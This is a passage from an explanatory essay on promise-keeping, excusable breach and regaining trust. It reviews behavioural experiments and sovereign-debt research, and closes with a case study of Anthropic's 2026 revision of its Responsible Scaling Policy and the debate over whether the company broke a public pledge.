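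Cruces and Trebesch calculated creditors' losses in 180 restructurings of debt that 68 countries owed to foreign banks and bondholders between 1970 and 2010. Creditors lost 37% on average, but the losses varied widely. After allowing for differences in the countries' economic condition, they found that governments that had imposed larger losses later paid higher interest relative to safe bonds and took longer to regain access to international markets.

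Luis Catão and Rui Mano (2017), in *Default Premium*, later used a longer historical record and also found that countries with a history of default pay noticeably more to borrow. The extra cost shrinks over time but remains five years after they return to the market.

These results suggest that lenders don't simply forget past losses, but it is less clear whether they punish governments for them. A government that imposes a large loss is often in deeper trouble than one that imposes a small loss, and statistical controls may not capture the whole difference. Lenders may then charge more because they expect another crisis, even if they have no wish to punish the government for the last one. Large losses may also coincide with hostile negotiations or weak political institutions, either of which could frighten investors.

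The size of a loss also doesn't show whether the government had an excuse. A country that loses a war may impose a large loss because it can't avoid one, while an opportunistic government may withhold a small amount that it could have paid. The correlation could therefore arise because creditors care only about how much they lost, or because they care about excuses and larger losses tend to be less excusable. A proper test of Grossman and Van Huyck's theory would compare governments that imposed similar losses, some for reasons that lenders accepted and some for reasons that they didn't.

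### A measurable loss or an excuse that others can check

An exit price works only if someone can measure what the other party loses. That loss is easier to measure when a translator abandons a pump manual than when she abandons a novel that the client wanted her in particular to translate. If a court values that preference at nothing, she pays too little to leave. They could fix a sum in the contract, but Shiffrin notes that American courts won't enforce one far above a rough estimate of the market loss. A deposit that the client already holds may protect him better, because he doesn't have to sue to get it.

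An excuse doesn't require an estimate of the loss, but the other party has to be able to confirm that the excusing event occurred. Wars, floods and court rulings are suitable because they are public. Being too busy is unsuitable because the translator can claim it every spring. The event should also be something she can't easily bring about herself. If a written offer above a certain sum allowed her to leave, for example, she could ask a friend to write one.

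The two designs can be combined. The translator might pay 2,000 if she leaves for better work and nothing if she is hospitalized, since she can afford the fee in the first case but may not be able to in the second. When the loss is hard to measure and the reason for leaving is hard to check, neither clause will protect the client, and he has to rely on her character or her concern for her reputation.

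## Experiments on keeping, breaking and repairing promises

Economists and psychologists have tested how far people can rely on one another's honesty and concern for reputation, mostly by giving volunteers a small sum of money and the option of letting a stranger down.

### Promises between strangers

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, put 460 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, into anonymous pairs. We can think of one member of each pair as an employer and the other as a worker, though they saw only the letters A and B. If the employer doesn't hire the worker, each gets $5. If he does, she can work or shirk. If she works, she gets $10, and the roll of a die gives him $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise. If she shirks, she gets $14 and he gets nothing. An employer who gets nothing therefore can't tell whether the worker shirked or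 he was unlucky.

Each pair played only once, so a selfish worker would always shirk, and an employer who expected this would never hire her. A promise to work shouldn't change this, because it is free to make and nobody can enforce it. But letting workers send the employer a written message first raised the share who chose to work from 44% to 67%, and the share of employers who hired from 56% to 74%. In a version where each got $7 if the employer didn't hire, messages raised the share of workers who chose to work from 25% to 49%.

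Among the workers who could send messages, 79% of those who promised to work did the work, compared with 33% of those who made no promise. This gap is probably larger than the effect of promising, since people who already intend to work are more likely to promise to. Comparing the groups with and without messages is more reliable, and gives a difference of 22 to 24 percentage points.

The wording of a promise may matter a good deal. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) later let workers send either a ready-made promise or nothing, and people behaved much as they had without any messages. Messages from employers to workers didn't help either.

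Fear of a bad reputation can't explain these results, because the employer never learned who the worker was or what she had done. She might still have worried about what the experimenters thought of her. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, designed to remove that worry. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

Charness and Dufwenberg think that people keep promises to avoid guilt, and that they feel guilty when they give others less than those others expected. Let *τ* be the probability that, in the worker's opinion, the employer gives to her working. He then expects 10*τ* dollars on average, and gets nothing if she shirks. If each dollar of his disappointment costs her *γ* dollars' worth of guilt, she works when

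14 − 10*γτ* < 10, which is the same as *γτ* > 0.4.

Suppose *γ* is 0.6. If she thinks he puts the chance that she will work at one half, *γτ* is 0.3 and she shirks. If she has promised to work and thinks the promise has raised his estimate to three quarters, *γτ* is 0.45 and she works. On this account, a promise binds her by changing what she thinks he expects.

To test this, Charness and Dufwenberg asked workers to guess how likely employers thought workers were to work. In every version of the game, those who worked guessed higher than those who shirked. When workers could send messages and the alternative was $5 each, the average guesses were 73% and 45%.

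### The promise or the expectation?

These guesses don't show whether the worker's guess or her intention to keep her word came first. A worker who means to keep her word simply because she gave it may also assume that the employer can tell, and so guess that he expects her to work. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate the two explanations.

In his experiment, 192 students in Jena played eight rounds and never met the same person twice. In each round, two students exchanged messages, and most of them promised to be generous. A computer then chose one of them to decide between keeping €14 and taking €10 while giving the other student the same chance of €12 as before. In half of the pairs, the computer first replaced the other student with someone from a different pair. The student making the decision knew about the swap and could read what the newcomer's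 earlier partner had promised. The newcomer didn't know about the swap.

In Vanberg's experiment, 73% of people were generous to a partner they had made a promise to themselves. Only 54% were generous to a newcomer who had received a promise from someone else, close to the 52% who were generous to a newcomer who had received no promise. Newcomers who had received a promise expected as much as original partners would have, so people who only wanted to avoid disappointing others would have treated the two alike. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word.

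Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, found evidence for the other explanation, that promisors respond to what promisees expect. In their experiment, chance decided whether the promisor got a choice. The promisee knew the odds but not the outcome, and so had more reason to count on the promise when the promisor was likely to get a choice. Promisors who got one behaved differently depending on how much the promisee had reason to expect.

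Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, tried to vary both promises and expectations. They repeated Vanberg's game in Rome with another 192 students, but made partner swaps either unlikely (25%) or likely (75%). Students who knew that a swap was likely counted less on the promises they had received. This had no clear effect on promisors who kept their original partners, who were generous 51% of the time when the partner expected a lot and 58% when the partner expected less. But expectations did seem to affect how promisors treated new partners who had received a promise from someone else.

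*Promises and partner-switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2023) added partner swaps to the original game between employers and workers, with 226 students in Rome. Contrary to Vanberg's finding, workers treated an employer who had received somebody else's promise almost as well as one who had received their own, and better than one who had received no promise.

The table shows how many people gave up the extra money, counting only those who had made a promise to their original partner.

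| Experiment | Partner had their own promise | Partner had someone else's promise | Partner had no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanberg, Jena | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, Rome 2015, swap unlikely | 51% | 47% | 24% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, Rome 2015, swap likely | 58% | 28% | 27% |
| Di Bartolomeo and colleagues, Rome 2019 | 74% | 70% | 59% |

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the games involved different kinds of commitment. In Vanberg's game, neither student knew who would decide, and they could write back and forth, so they could strike a deal in which each promised because the other did. In the original game, only the worker could promise. People may strongly dislike breaking an agreement, but keep a one-sided promise mostly because the other person is counting on it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing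 the results. None of these experiments is strong evidence on its own. Students in the same session influence one another, so the main statistical tests treat each session as a single observation, and no experiment with swaps had more than eight sessions.

A promise may also be evidence of the character of the person who makes it. In the 2019 experiment, just under half of the messages contained a promise. Workers who had promised were generous to 59% of the employers who had received no promise from anyone, compared with 39% for workers who hadn't promised. In Jena, where 79% of the messages contained a promise, people who had promised treated newcomers no better than people who hadn't promised did. A promise is probably better evidence of good character when many people decline to make one than when everybody makes one routinely.

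The dispute matters most to the translator when she considers warning the client. If she only wants to avoid disappointing him, she can ease her conscience by telling him early, before he relies on her further. An early warning would still help him if she cares about keeping her word for its own sake, but she will still feel that she has broken it. Moral philosophers similarly disagree about whether the obligation to keep a promise comes from the expectation it creates, but these experiments measure only what motivates people, which may differ from what they owe.

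### Larger sums and promises that are better broken

When they made their promises, the participants in these games knew exactly what they would have to give up to keep them, as Parfit's hitchhiker does. None of their commitments turned bad because of later events.

Keeping the promise was also better for the pair in total. The worker and the employer together get an average of $20 if she works and $14 if she shirks. The translator's promise is different, because she and the client together would save 3,000 if she left.

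We can put the translator's figures into Charness and Dufwenberg's model. A worker who shirks gains $4 and costs the employer up to $10 he was expecting, so she needs a *γ* of at least 0.4 to resist. The translator gains 5,000 by leaving and costs the client 2,000. Even if he was certain she would stay, she needs a *γ* above 2.5 to do so, about six times as much. If she pays him the 2,000, he ends up with as much money as he expected, and this kind of guilt gives her no reason to stay. So many people who kept their word in the laboratory might break it in her position.

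The two explanations also have different implications for larger sums. If we multiply every payment by a thousand, the gain from shirking and the guilt over the employer's loss both grow a thousandfold, so the condition *γτ* > 0.4 stays the same. But someone with a fixed dislike of breaking her word, worth $5 to her, will resist a temptation of $4 and give in to one of $4,000. So we can't say how well the results would carry over to larger sums without knowing which motive was at work.

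The experiments reveal little about whether people keep fewer promises when doing so costs more, because the sums were so small. Keeping a promise cost $4 in Santa Barbara. In Jena it cost €4, but the experimenter paid for only one round in eight, so the average cost was 50 cents a round. In Rome it cost 20 to 25 cents. People kept their promises 79% of the time in Santa Barbara, 73% in Jena and between 51% and 74% in Rome. There is no sign that they kept fewer as the cost rose, but the countries and the rules differed too.

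### Imagining the conversation

In everyday life, people can also ask to be let off. Chennells and Michael propose that people first rehearse the request in their heads, which they call virtual bargaining. James pictures telling Giulia that he would rather not go for the walk, and imagines what she would say and how he would feel. He may also picture meeting her a week later and having to apologise. He then acts on the feeling this leaves him with, such as dread or relief. That feeling lets him compare things that have no common measure, such as a morning in bed and a friend's wasted journey.

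If he asks, Giulia may also decide that he was never very keen on walking, or that he is too impulsive to make plans with. That risk can make asking seem worse than going, so people sometimes keep a commitment that the other person would happily have cancelled.

Chennells and Michael offer this as a theory, and its predictions still need testing. They support it with studies in which people feel committed without having promised anything. For example, people persist longer at a boring task when they believe a partner has put a lot of effort into it. Chennells and Michael also imagine two colleagues who have smoked together every afternoon for years. The colleagues have never agreed to meet, but one who stays away will feel she owes the other an explanation.

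Children seem to notice disappointment before they fully understand promises. In a 1988 study by Mant and Perner, described by Chennells and Michael, children aged five to ten heard about Peter, who doesn't turn up at the swimming pool, leaving Fiona on her own. In one version he had agreed to meet her, and in the other he hadn't. Only the oldest group, whose average age was nine and a half, thought he was naughtier if he had agreed. The three-year-olds who cared how a puppet left their game may therefore not yet have understood what difference a promise makes.

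On this theory, people ultimately care about their relationships and reputation, and they meet their obligations as a means to those ends. This fits badly with Vanberg's results. His students were anonymous and would never deal with each other again, and a new partner who had received someone else's promise expected just as much as an original partner. Yet students treated partners better when they had made the promise themselves. Perhaps a few friendly messages were enough to create a small relationship. The theory could then still be right, but it would be hard to distinguish from a simple preference for keeping one's word.

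In *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*, Krupka, Leider and Jiang let participants try to renegotiate their promises in a game based on trust. Most people made promises and largely kept them, even when this was costly. Many never tried to renegotiate, although they had nothing to lose strategically by trying. People became more trustworthy after a successful renegotiation. If the translator is putting off the call because she expects it to go badly, she should probably make it anyway. The client may accept new terms, and the translator may find those easier to keep.

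### What observers think of people who change course

Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, studied how observers judge people who give up a project, because executives they taught kept insisting that a leader who abandons a commitment loses trust. They recruited 3,888 Americans online for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks.

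The experiments used the same story. A company has finished 90% of the work on a new product when a competitor launches a better one. The chief executive can pay to finish the product or abandon it. Psychologists call continuing with a failing course of action like this one "escalation of commitment". In earlier research with a very similar story, but with no money already spent, over 85% of people chose not to invest.

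In the first experiment, 429 people rated an executive who had done one or the other. They rated the one who finished the product higher on integrity (4.10 against 3.77) and goodwill (3.65 against 3.35). The difference in competence was smaller and may have been due to chance. They also thought he was funnier, which suggests that part of the effect was that they liked him better.

In the second experiment, 602 people received some money and could send any part of it to the person who had supposedly made the decision. The experimenters tripled the amount sent. People sent 60% of their money to someone who had finished the product and 47% to someone who had cut the losses, or 29% more to the one who had finished, based on the unrounded figures.

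The third experiment tested whether this trust was deserved. Dorison and colleagues had 1,589 people make the decision themselves and then say how much of the tripled money they would give back. Those who finished the product returned 35% and those who cut their losses returned 31%. On average, a dollar sent to someone who finished would have brought back $1.05, compared with 93 cents from someone who cut their losses. So observers were right to prefer people who persisted. But the typical spread within each group was about 24 percentage points, six times the gap between the groups, so the decision is a weak guide to how much any one person will return.

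It would be rash to base advice to the translator on these figures, but they indicate how much leaving might damage her good name. If leaving reduced its value in the same proportion as the drop from 60 to 47, about 22%, she would lose about 2,000 of the 9,000 it is worth. That is less than the 3,000 she saves by leaving and compensating the client.

Her real loss could easily be larger, because she would be breaking her word, while the executive in the story dropped a product he had never promised anyone he would finish. It could also be smaller, because the observers knew nothing about him except this one decision. Her customers may have years of good work to weigh against the broken promise, and they may hear that she paid. Dorison and colleagues also note that their sums were small and that people didn't deal with each other repeatedly. Over several years, investors might lose patience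 with an executive who kept finishing products that nobody wanted.

People were no more likely to persist when they knew that an observer would see their decision. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' standards so thoroughly that they follow them even in private. Being watched did change behavior in a related experiment, reported in Jillian Jordan and colleagues' *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). Participants could pay to help someone, and could check the price before deciding. They checked less often when others would know whether they had checked. Observers put more trust in people who helped without checking, and those people were in fact more trustworthy.

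This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep only her wise promises and still be trusted. A translator who reconsiders her commitment to a book each time she gets a better offer may lose some of the client's trust, even if she always decides to stay.

### Giving a reason for the change

Political scientists have run similar experiments on threats. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked Americans to judge an imaginary president's response to one country invading another. Some read that the president had stayed out from the start, and others that he had threatened to use force but then stayed out. People disapproved more of the president who had made the empty threat, and their disapproval grew with how far he had gone before backing down. Many worried about the United States' reputation.

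The penalty for backing down depends partly on the president's explanation. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), found that people were considerably more forgiving when the president said that new information had changed his mind. This gives some support to the distinction between a promise that was foolish from the start and one that later events made unwise. However, the respondents were judging a president in a story and had little reason to suspect that he had made the information up. A real president who backs down has an incentive to claim that he has learned something new, so his opponents have good reason to doubt him.

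In McDonough School of Business' *Research Explores How to Maintain Trust When Pivoting From Failing Projects*, Dorison describes later research with Ariella Kristal on managers who give up failing projects. To their surprise, explaining why money already spent shouldn't affect the decision did little to preserve trust. It helped more when the manager said publicly, in advance, what would make him change course. For example, he might announce that he will switch to a new advertising campaign if sales haven't reached a certain level after three months. The announcement doesn't have to be binding.

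These findings are compatible with those of Levendusky and Horowitz. A president who cites new information is claiming that the facts have changed, while a manager who explains sunk costs is claiming only that his reasoning is correct. His staff can accept the reasoning and still wonder which of his other plans he will drop next. If he told them beforehand what would make him drop the plan, they can see that he is doing what he said he would.

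Kristal and Dorison also found that when a manager announces at the start what would make him give up, his team may have less confidence in the project and less motivation to work on it. A translator who opens negotiations by listing what would make her abandon the book could have the same problem.

### Regaining trust after a breach

In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had participants play several rounds of a game in which they could hand money to a partner, who could return some of it or keep it all. The partner at first kept the money and later began to return it. If the partner had only been selfish, trust recovered well after several rounds of decent behaviour. If he had also deceived the participant about what he would do, trust never fully recovered, even when he apologised, promised to change and kept that promise.

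A promise to do better sped up the recovery of trust, but it worked less well after a deception, presumably because the participant had already heard one false promise. This is a strong reason for the translator not to hand in the rushed draft. If the client finds out, she will have trouble regaining his trust by any means, whereas if she leaves openly, she can still hope to win it back with good work. It is less clear how people would treat someone who promised sincerely and then realized that the promise was a mistake. The client may think her promise was a lie from the start, so she may need to show him that the better offers came later.

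Whether an apology helps seems to depend on what it admits. Peter Kim and colleagues, in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), asked students to judge an applicant for an accounting job who was accused of filing an incorrect tax return for an earlier client. Some heard that she hadn't known the rules, and others that she had broken them on purpose. She either apologised or denied it. Apologising restored more trust than denial when she was accused of incompetence, but less when she was accused of dishonesty.

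One explanation is that people think incompetence can be corrected but take a single dishonest act as a sign of a person's character, so apologising for dishonesty confirms their worst suspicion. Denial is risky, though, because when evidence of guilt came out later, people trusted the applicant more if she had apologised than if she had denied it.

The translator who never checked her inbox is therefore in a fairly good position to apologise, because she can truthfully say that she managed her diary badly and explain how she will avoid it next time. The translator who leaves for a better-paid job has a harder task, because to apologise honestly she must admit that she put money before her promise. She can't deny leaving, since the client knows she has gone, and a false excuse would add deception, after which trust recovers least. She may do better to rely less on the apology and more on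 compensation. Kim and colleagues compared only what the applicant said, and their students had no money at stake and had not been wronged, so we can only guess how much a payment would add.

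## A case from 2026, Anthropic's change to its scaling policy

In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew a public pledge with far more at stake than the few dollars in these experiments. It had said it would stop building more powerful AI whenever it couldn't take the precautions it thought necessary. Its critics argued about whether it had broken a promise, and what should follow if it had. Hardly any of them argued that it should have kept the pledge whatever happened.

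### What Anthropic had pledged

Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Scaling means making AI systems more capable, for instance by training them with more computing power. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions for more capable models. For example, before training a model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, Anthropic would have to make sure the model would be hard for criminals to steal. The company committed, in bold type, to pause scaling or delay releasing new models whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its ability to take the required precautions.

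In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for scaling policies and said it was "unilaterally adopting" its own. It said the commitment to pause was perhaps the most notable part. In a footnote to the policy, Anthropic also said that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that wouldn't make it acceptable for its own models to do so.

The pledge had exceptions. Williams and Freund (2026) explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, went further by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then press the American government to act.

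Anthropic also said from the start that it would revise the policy as it learned more. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the board had to approve any change after consulting the Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. But the pledge remained through several revisions. The last version before the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

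Employees seem to have described the pledge in even stronger terms, judging by the evidence Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) collects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, a longtime member of the AI safety community, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses. Some also told him the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers.

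Those conversations were private, but in one public exchange, a critic complained that the policy left it unclear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear, quoted the passage in bold and called such complaints lazy. He has since said that he was only explaining where the lines were and had never claimed that Anthropic couldn't move them.

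Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks critics have taken Hubinger's reply out of context. But he concedes that much of the first policy, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they now appear. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself among those at fault. His admission is stronger evidence than critics' recollections and makes it hard to believe that outsiders simply misread the policy.

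### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved the most demanding precautions into the second group.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
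| Adequate safeguards aren't ready | No training or deployment, with an exception if a rival is about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards | Delay required only if Anthropic clearly leads, or if all its close rivals can show that they have contained the risk |
| Safeguards already in use | Required | Required |
| Protection against theft by states | Required once AI can dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
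| Further safeguards | Binding standards, which Anthropic had largely still to define | A public roadmap of non-binding goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |
| Public account of the risks | Key material from its assessments | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |

The two remaining conditions for delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. A delay under the first condition would end once Anthropic no longer thought it had a significant lead. The company also promised that if any rival had a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it would make a significant effort to match it, though it wouldn't necessarily delay a model to do so.

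If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. A report requires outside review only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has heavily redacted the public version.

### Why Anthropic wanted to change it

Anthropic's main reason is that its rivals wouldn't pause. It argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

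In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) also says the thresholds hadn't worked as it hoped. It had expected that once a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other companies to act. But the test results were ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competing over AI than in making it safe.

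Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that no model had crossed one, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed a lower threshold, for automating the work of a junior researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

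Suppose a company would lose 100 if it denied that a model had crossed a threshold and people later learned that it had. If the company thinks the chance of this is *p*, and cares only about its own losses, it will declare the model dangerous when 100*p* is more than it would lose by declaring. If it then has to halt, and would lose 80 by doing so, it will declare only if *p* exceeds 80%. If it only has to publish an embarrassing report, and would lose 5, it will declare if *p* exceeds 5%. When the tests leave *p* at about a half, the company will tell the public only if it doesn't have to halt, and it will then carry on building the model.

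### Karnofsky's case against hard commitments

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He hoped the policies would push companies to work urgently on safety, give governments tested practices to turn into law, and build agreement about the risks. He says he never saw a voluntary pause as their main purpose. In his view, a rigid commitment is useful if the people making it can predict well enough what will need doing. If they can't, it may commit them to the wrong task, and staff who think a rule is unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

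Karnofsky's best evidence comes from inside Anthropic. The old policy required the company to make it very hard for users to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. This took work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic wouldn't have managed it without something like the policy. The next level was generally understood to require protection against theft by states. He saw no plausible way to meet that requirement in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste effort, or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He compares the two requirements to goals in running, saying he runs a faster 5K when he is trying to beat his personal record than when he is trying to beat the world record.

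Karnofsky spent a year trying to replace the old policy, but his account of it is specific and he credits it for its successes. One of those successes could also count against his case for replacing it, since Anthropic met that target under the threat of a halt. He thinks the threat mattered less than everyone in the company knowing that its leaders had publicly declared the goal. The new roadmap will test this, because it keeps the public goals and drops the threat.

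He also explains why Anthropic didn't wait to drop the pledge until it needed the exception for rivals. Waiting would have left staff with two incompatible plans to work from, and other companies would have learned that they could drop such commitments when keeping them became inconvenient. He says it might be right one day for Anthropic to pause alone, but he doesn't trust himself to specify the circumstances in advance.

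This is a strong argument for promising less in the first place, as a translator might decide to stop accepting books so far ahead. It is weaker as an argument about a pledge Anthropic had already made. Karnofsky wishes people would judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. But that presumption is most of what a commitment adds to a statement of intent. He says it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, without every change being hard, but outsiders wanted a firm pledge largely because they can't easily tell a company's good reasons from its bad ones.

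### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it always publicly claimed the right to revise the policy. METR's 2023 outline of such policies recommended an escape clause in case less cautious companies rushed ahead, and Anthropic's policy had one. Anyone who relies on a document whose authors say they will change it accepts some risk that they will.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic technically reserved this right, but thinks it broke an important promise. He says the old exception was for emergencies, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach the dangerous thresholds first.

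The texts give him some support. In 2023, Anthropic said that revisions would define the higher safety levels and make "course corrections" to the existing ones. A reader could fairly have expected the company to adjust its precautions, but not to drop the rule that it would stop if they weren't in place. Anthropic also used its general power to revise, before the situation it feared had arisen, rather than the exception for rivals.

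If that power let Anthropic drop the pledge whenever keeping it seemed unwise, outsiders could learn little from the pledge beyond what Anthropic expected to want. Anthropic could hardly have called such a pledge the most notable part of its policy. So it probably stayed within its own rules, but it let down people who had reasonably believed the pledge.

It is harder to establish how many people relied on the pledge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, claims that Anthropic and its staff used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agrees that it played some part in recruitment, but thinks the earlier impression that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities mattered more. He disputes the claim about regulation, because he saw voluntary commitments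 as a trial run for laws. Karnofsky has said he is surprised at how few specific examples he has seen of who promised what, and who made plans because of it. It is reasonable to ask for such examples, though people who chose an employer partly because of a pledge may not want to discuss it in public.

Mowshowitz's best argument holds even if Anthropic was right to change course. Habryka, whom he quotes, thinks that the old policy was unworkable, that Anthropic was right to abandon it, and that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its promise. This fits Owens's view that someone can be justified in breaking a promise and still wrong the promisee. Habryka and Mowshowitz also have a practical reason for holding the company to account. No court would enforce the pledge, so the only penalty for breaking it was public anger. If people forgive every change that seems sensible,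 the next company will have little reason to think carefully before it promises.

### Who could have released Anthropic?

Anthropic made its pledge to the public, so no single person or group could release the company from it. Employees who had joined because of the pledge, officials who had treated it as an example to follow, and people whom a dangerous model might harm all had some claim as recipients of the promise, and none of them could waive it for the others.

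The board's approval didn't release Anthropic from its commitment, because the board acts for Anthropic. The Trust was a little more like a Church superior who can excuse a person from a vow, but Anthropic only had to consult it. Karnofsky collected feedback on previews in private. The company could instead have published a draft and invited objections, which wouldn't have released it either but would have shown how many people objected and why.

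Anthropic openly dropped its commitment and offered something else in its place. It says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Doing so would have been like the translator's rushed draft. Williams and Freund consider two other options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the pledge and used the exception for rivals, but then it would have had a motive to claim that its own models added little to the risk. They think that dropping the pledge and explaining why was better than either.

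### Notice, explanation and what Anthropic offered instead

The public learned of the change on the day it took effect. According to Thomas, many staff could follow early discussion of a similar change from January 2025, and drafts circulated more widely inside the company for at least three months before publication. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. That May, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the pledge still in it. Anthropic may not have decided by then, but people who read the pledge that spring could not have known it was in doubt.

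On the other hand, Anthropic says that it gave up the pledge before reaching the levels at which it expected the requirements to become unworkable. Mowshowitz credits it for this, saying that breaking a commitment openly in advance shows more integrity than breaking it silently later. The early notice gave governments and rivals time to adjust, but it came too late for anyone who had already taken a job because of the pledge.

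The explanations were long and mostly frank, but they don't quite agree. In the announcement, Anthropic puts much of the blame on ambiguous tests and an unfavourable political climate. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that he was mainly correcting a design flaw. The difference matters because people in the experiments were more forgiving when new information led someone to change course.

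Anthropic also says that when it wrote the first policy, it already knew it probably couldn't meet some of the later requirements alone, and hoped governments would be helping by then. That puts it closer to the translator who took a gamble and lost than to the one who faced an unforeseeable court ruling. If Anthropic had stated plainly in the pledge that keeping it depended on governments acting in time, people could have decided how much to rely on it.

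The announcement contains no apology, though Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and Thomas expresses regret for his part. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denied that it was making any U-turn. His denial would be hard to reconcile with Thomas's view that people had good reason to think the pledge was firm.

Whether the Risk Reports and the roadmap are a fair substitute depends on what the pledge was for. If it was meant to make Anthropic work harder on safety and help governments write rules, as Karnofsky believes, they may serve that purpose better than the pledge did. If it was meant to assure people that Anthropic wouldn't build a model it couldn't make safe, they don't replace it, because a report can describe a danger without preventing it.

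Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then warmed to it, mainly because of the reports and the roadmap. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will drop their own pledges without offering anything in return. They also suggest that Anthropic could have committed to more, such as minimum staffing for the goals on its roadmap, without waiting for its rivals.

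### What followed

By early April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of the roadmap's first goals, including the launch of some ambitious research projects on security. In version 3.1 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. Version 3.2, later that month, strengthened outside checks a little by letting the Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 followed in May, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The company had revised the policy four times in less than five months. Most of the changes it described were modest, but they fit Karnofsky's view of the policy as a work in progress better than the view of it as a binding commitment.

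Some readers don't believe the new commitments. When Thomas wrote that Anthropic was now "committed" to reporting on its internal models, Habryka objected to the word, and Mowshowitz proposed "intending" instead. Mowshowitz also promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever takes a long pause that seriously hurts the company. Williams and Freund expect trust to depend on whether the company follows its new policy.

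These are the opinions of a few people who follow AI safety closely, and they don't show how far trust fell among officials, customers or job applicants. Even with a good survey, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the revision, because other events also affected opinions of Anthropic. Mowshowitz, for example, thought better of the company for standing up to the US Department of War in a separate dispute. Nobody can check whether Anthropic would really have paused if it had left its pledge in place, whether its rivals would have raced ahead, or whether it would have been more trusted.

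In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI companies accept embedded outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to do so whether or not its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it. Outsiders should find this commitment easier to check than the old one, because the evaluators can say whether they have the access they need. It probably also requires a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, so even if Anthropic keeps it, that will be weak evidence of what the company would do if a commitment required a large one.
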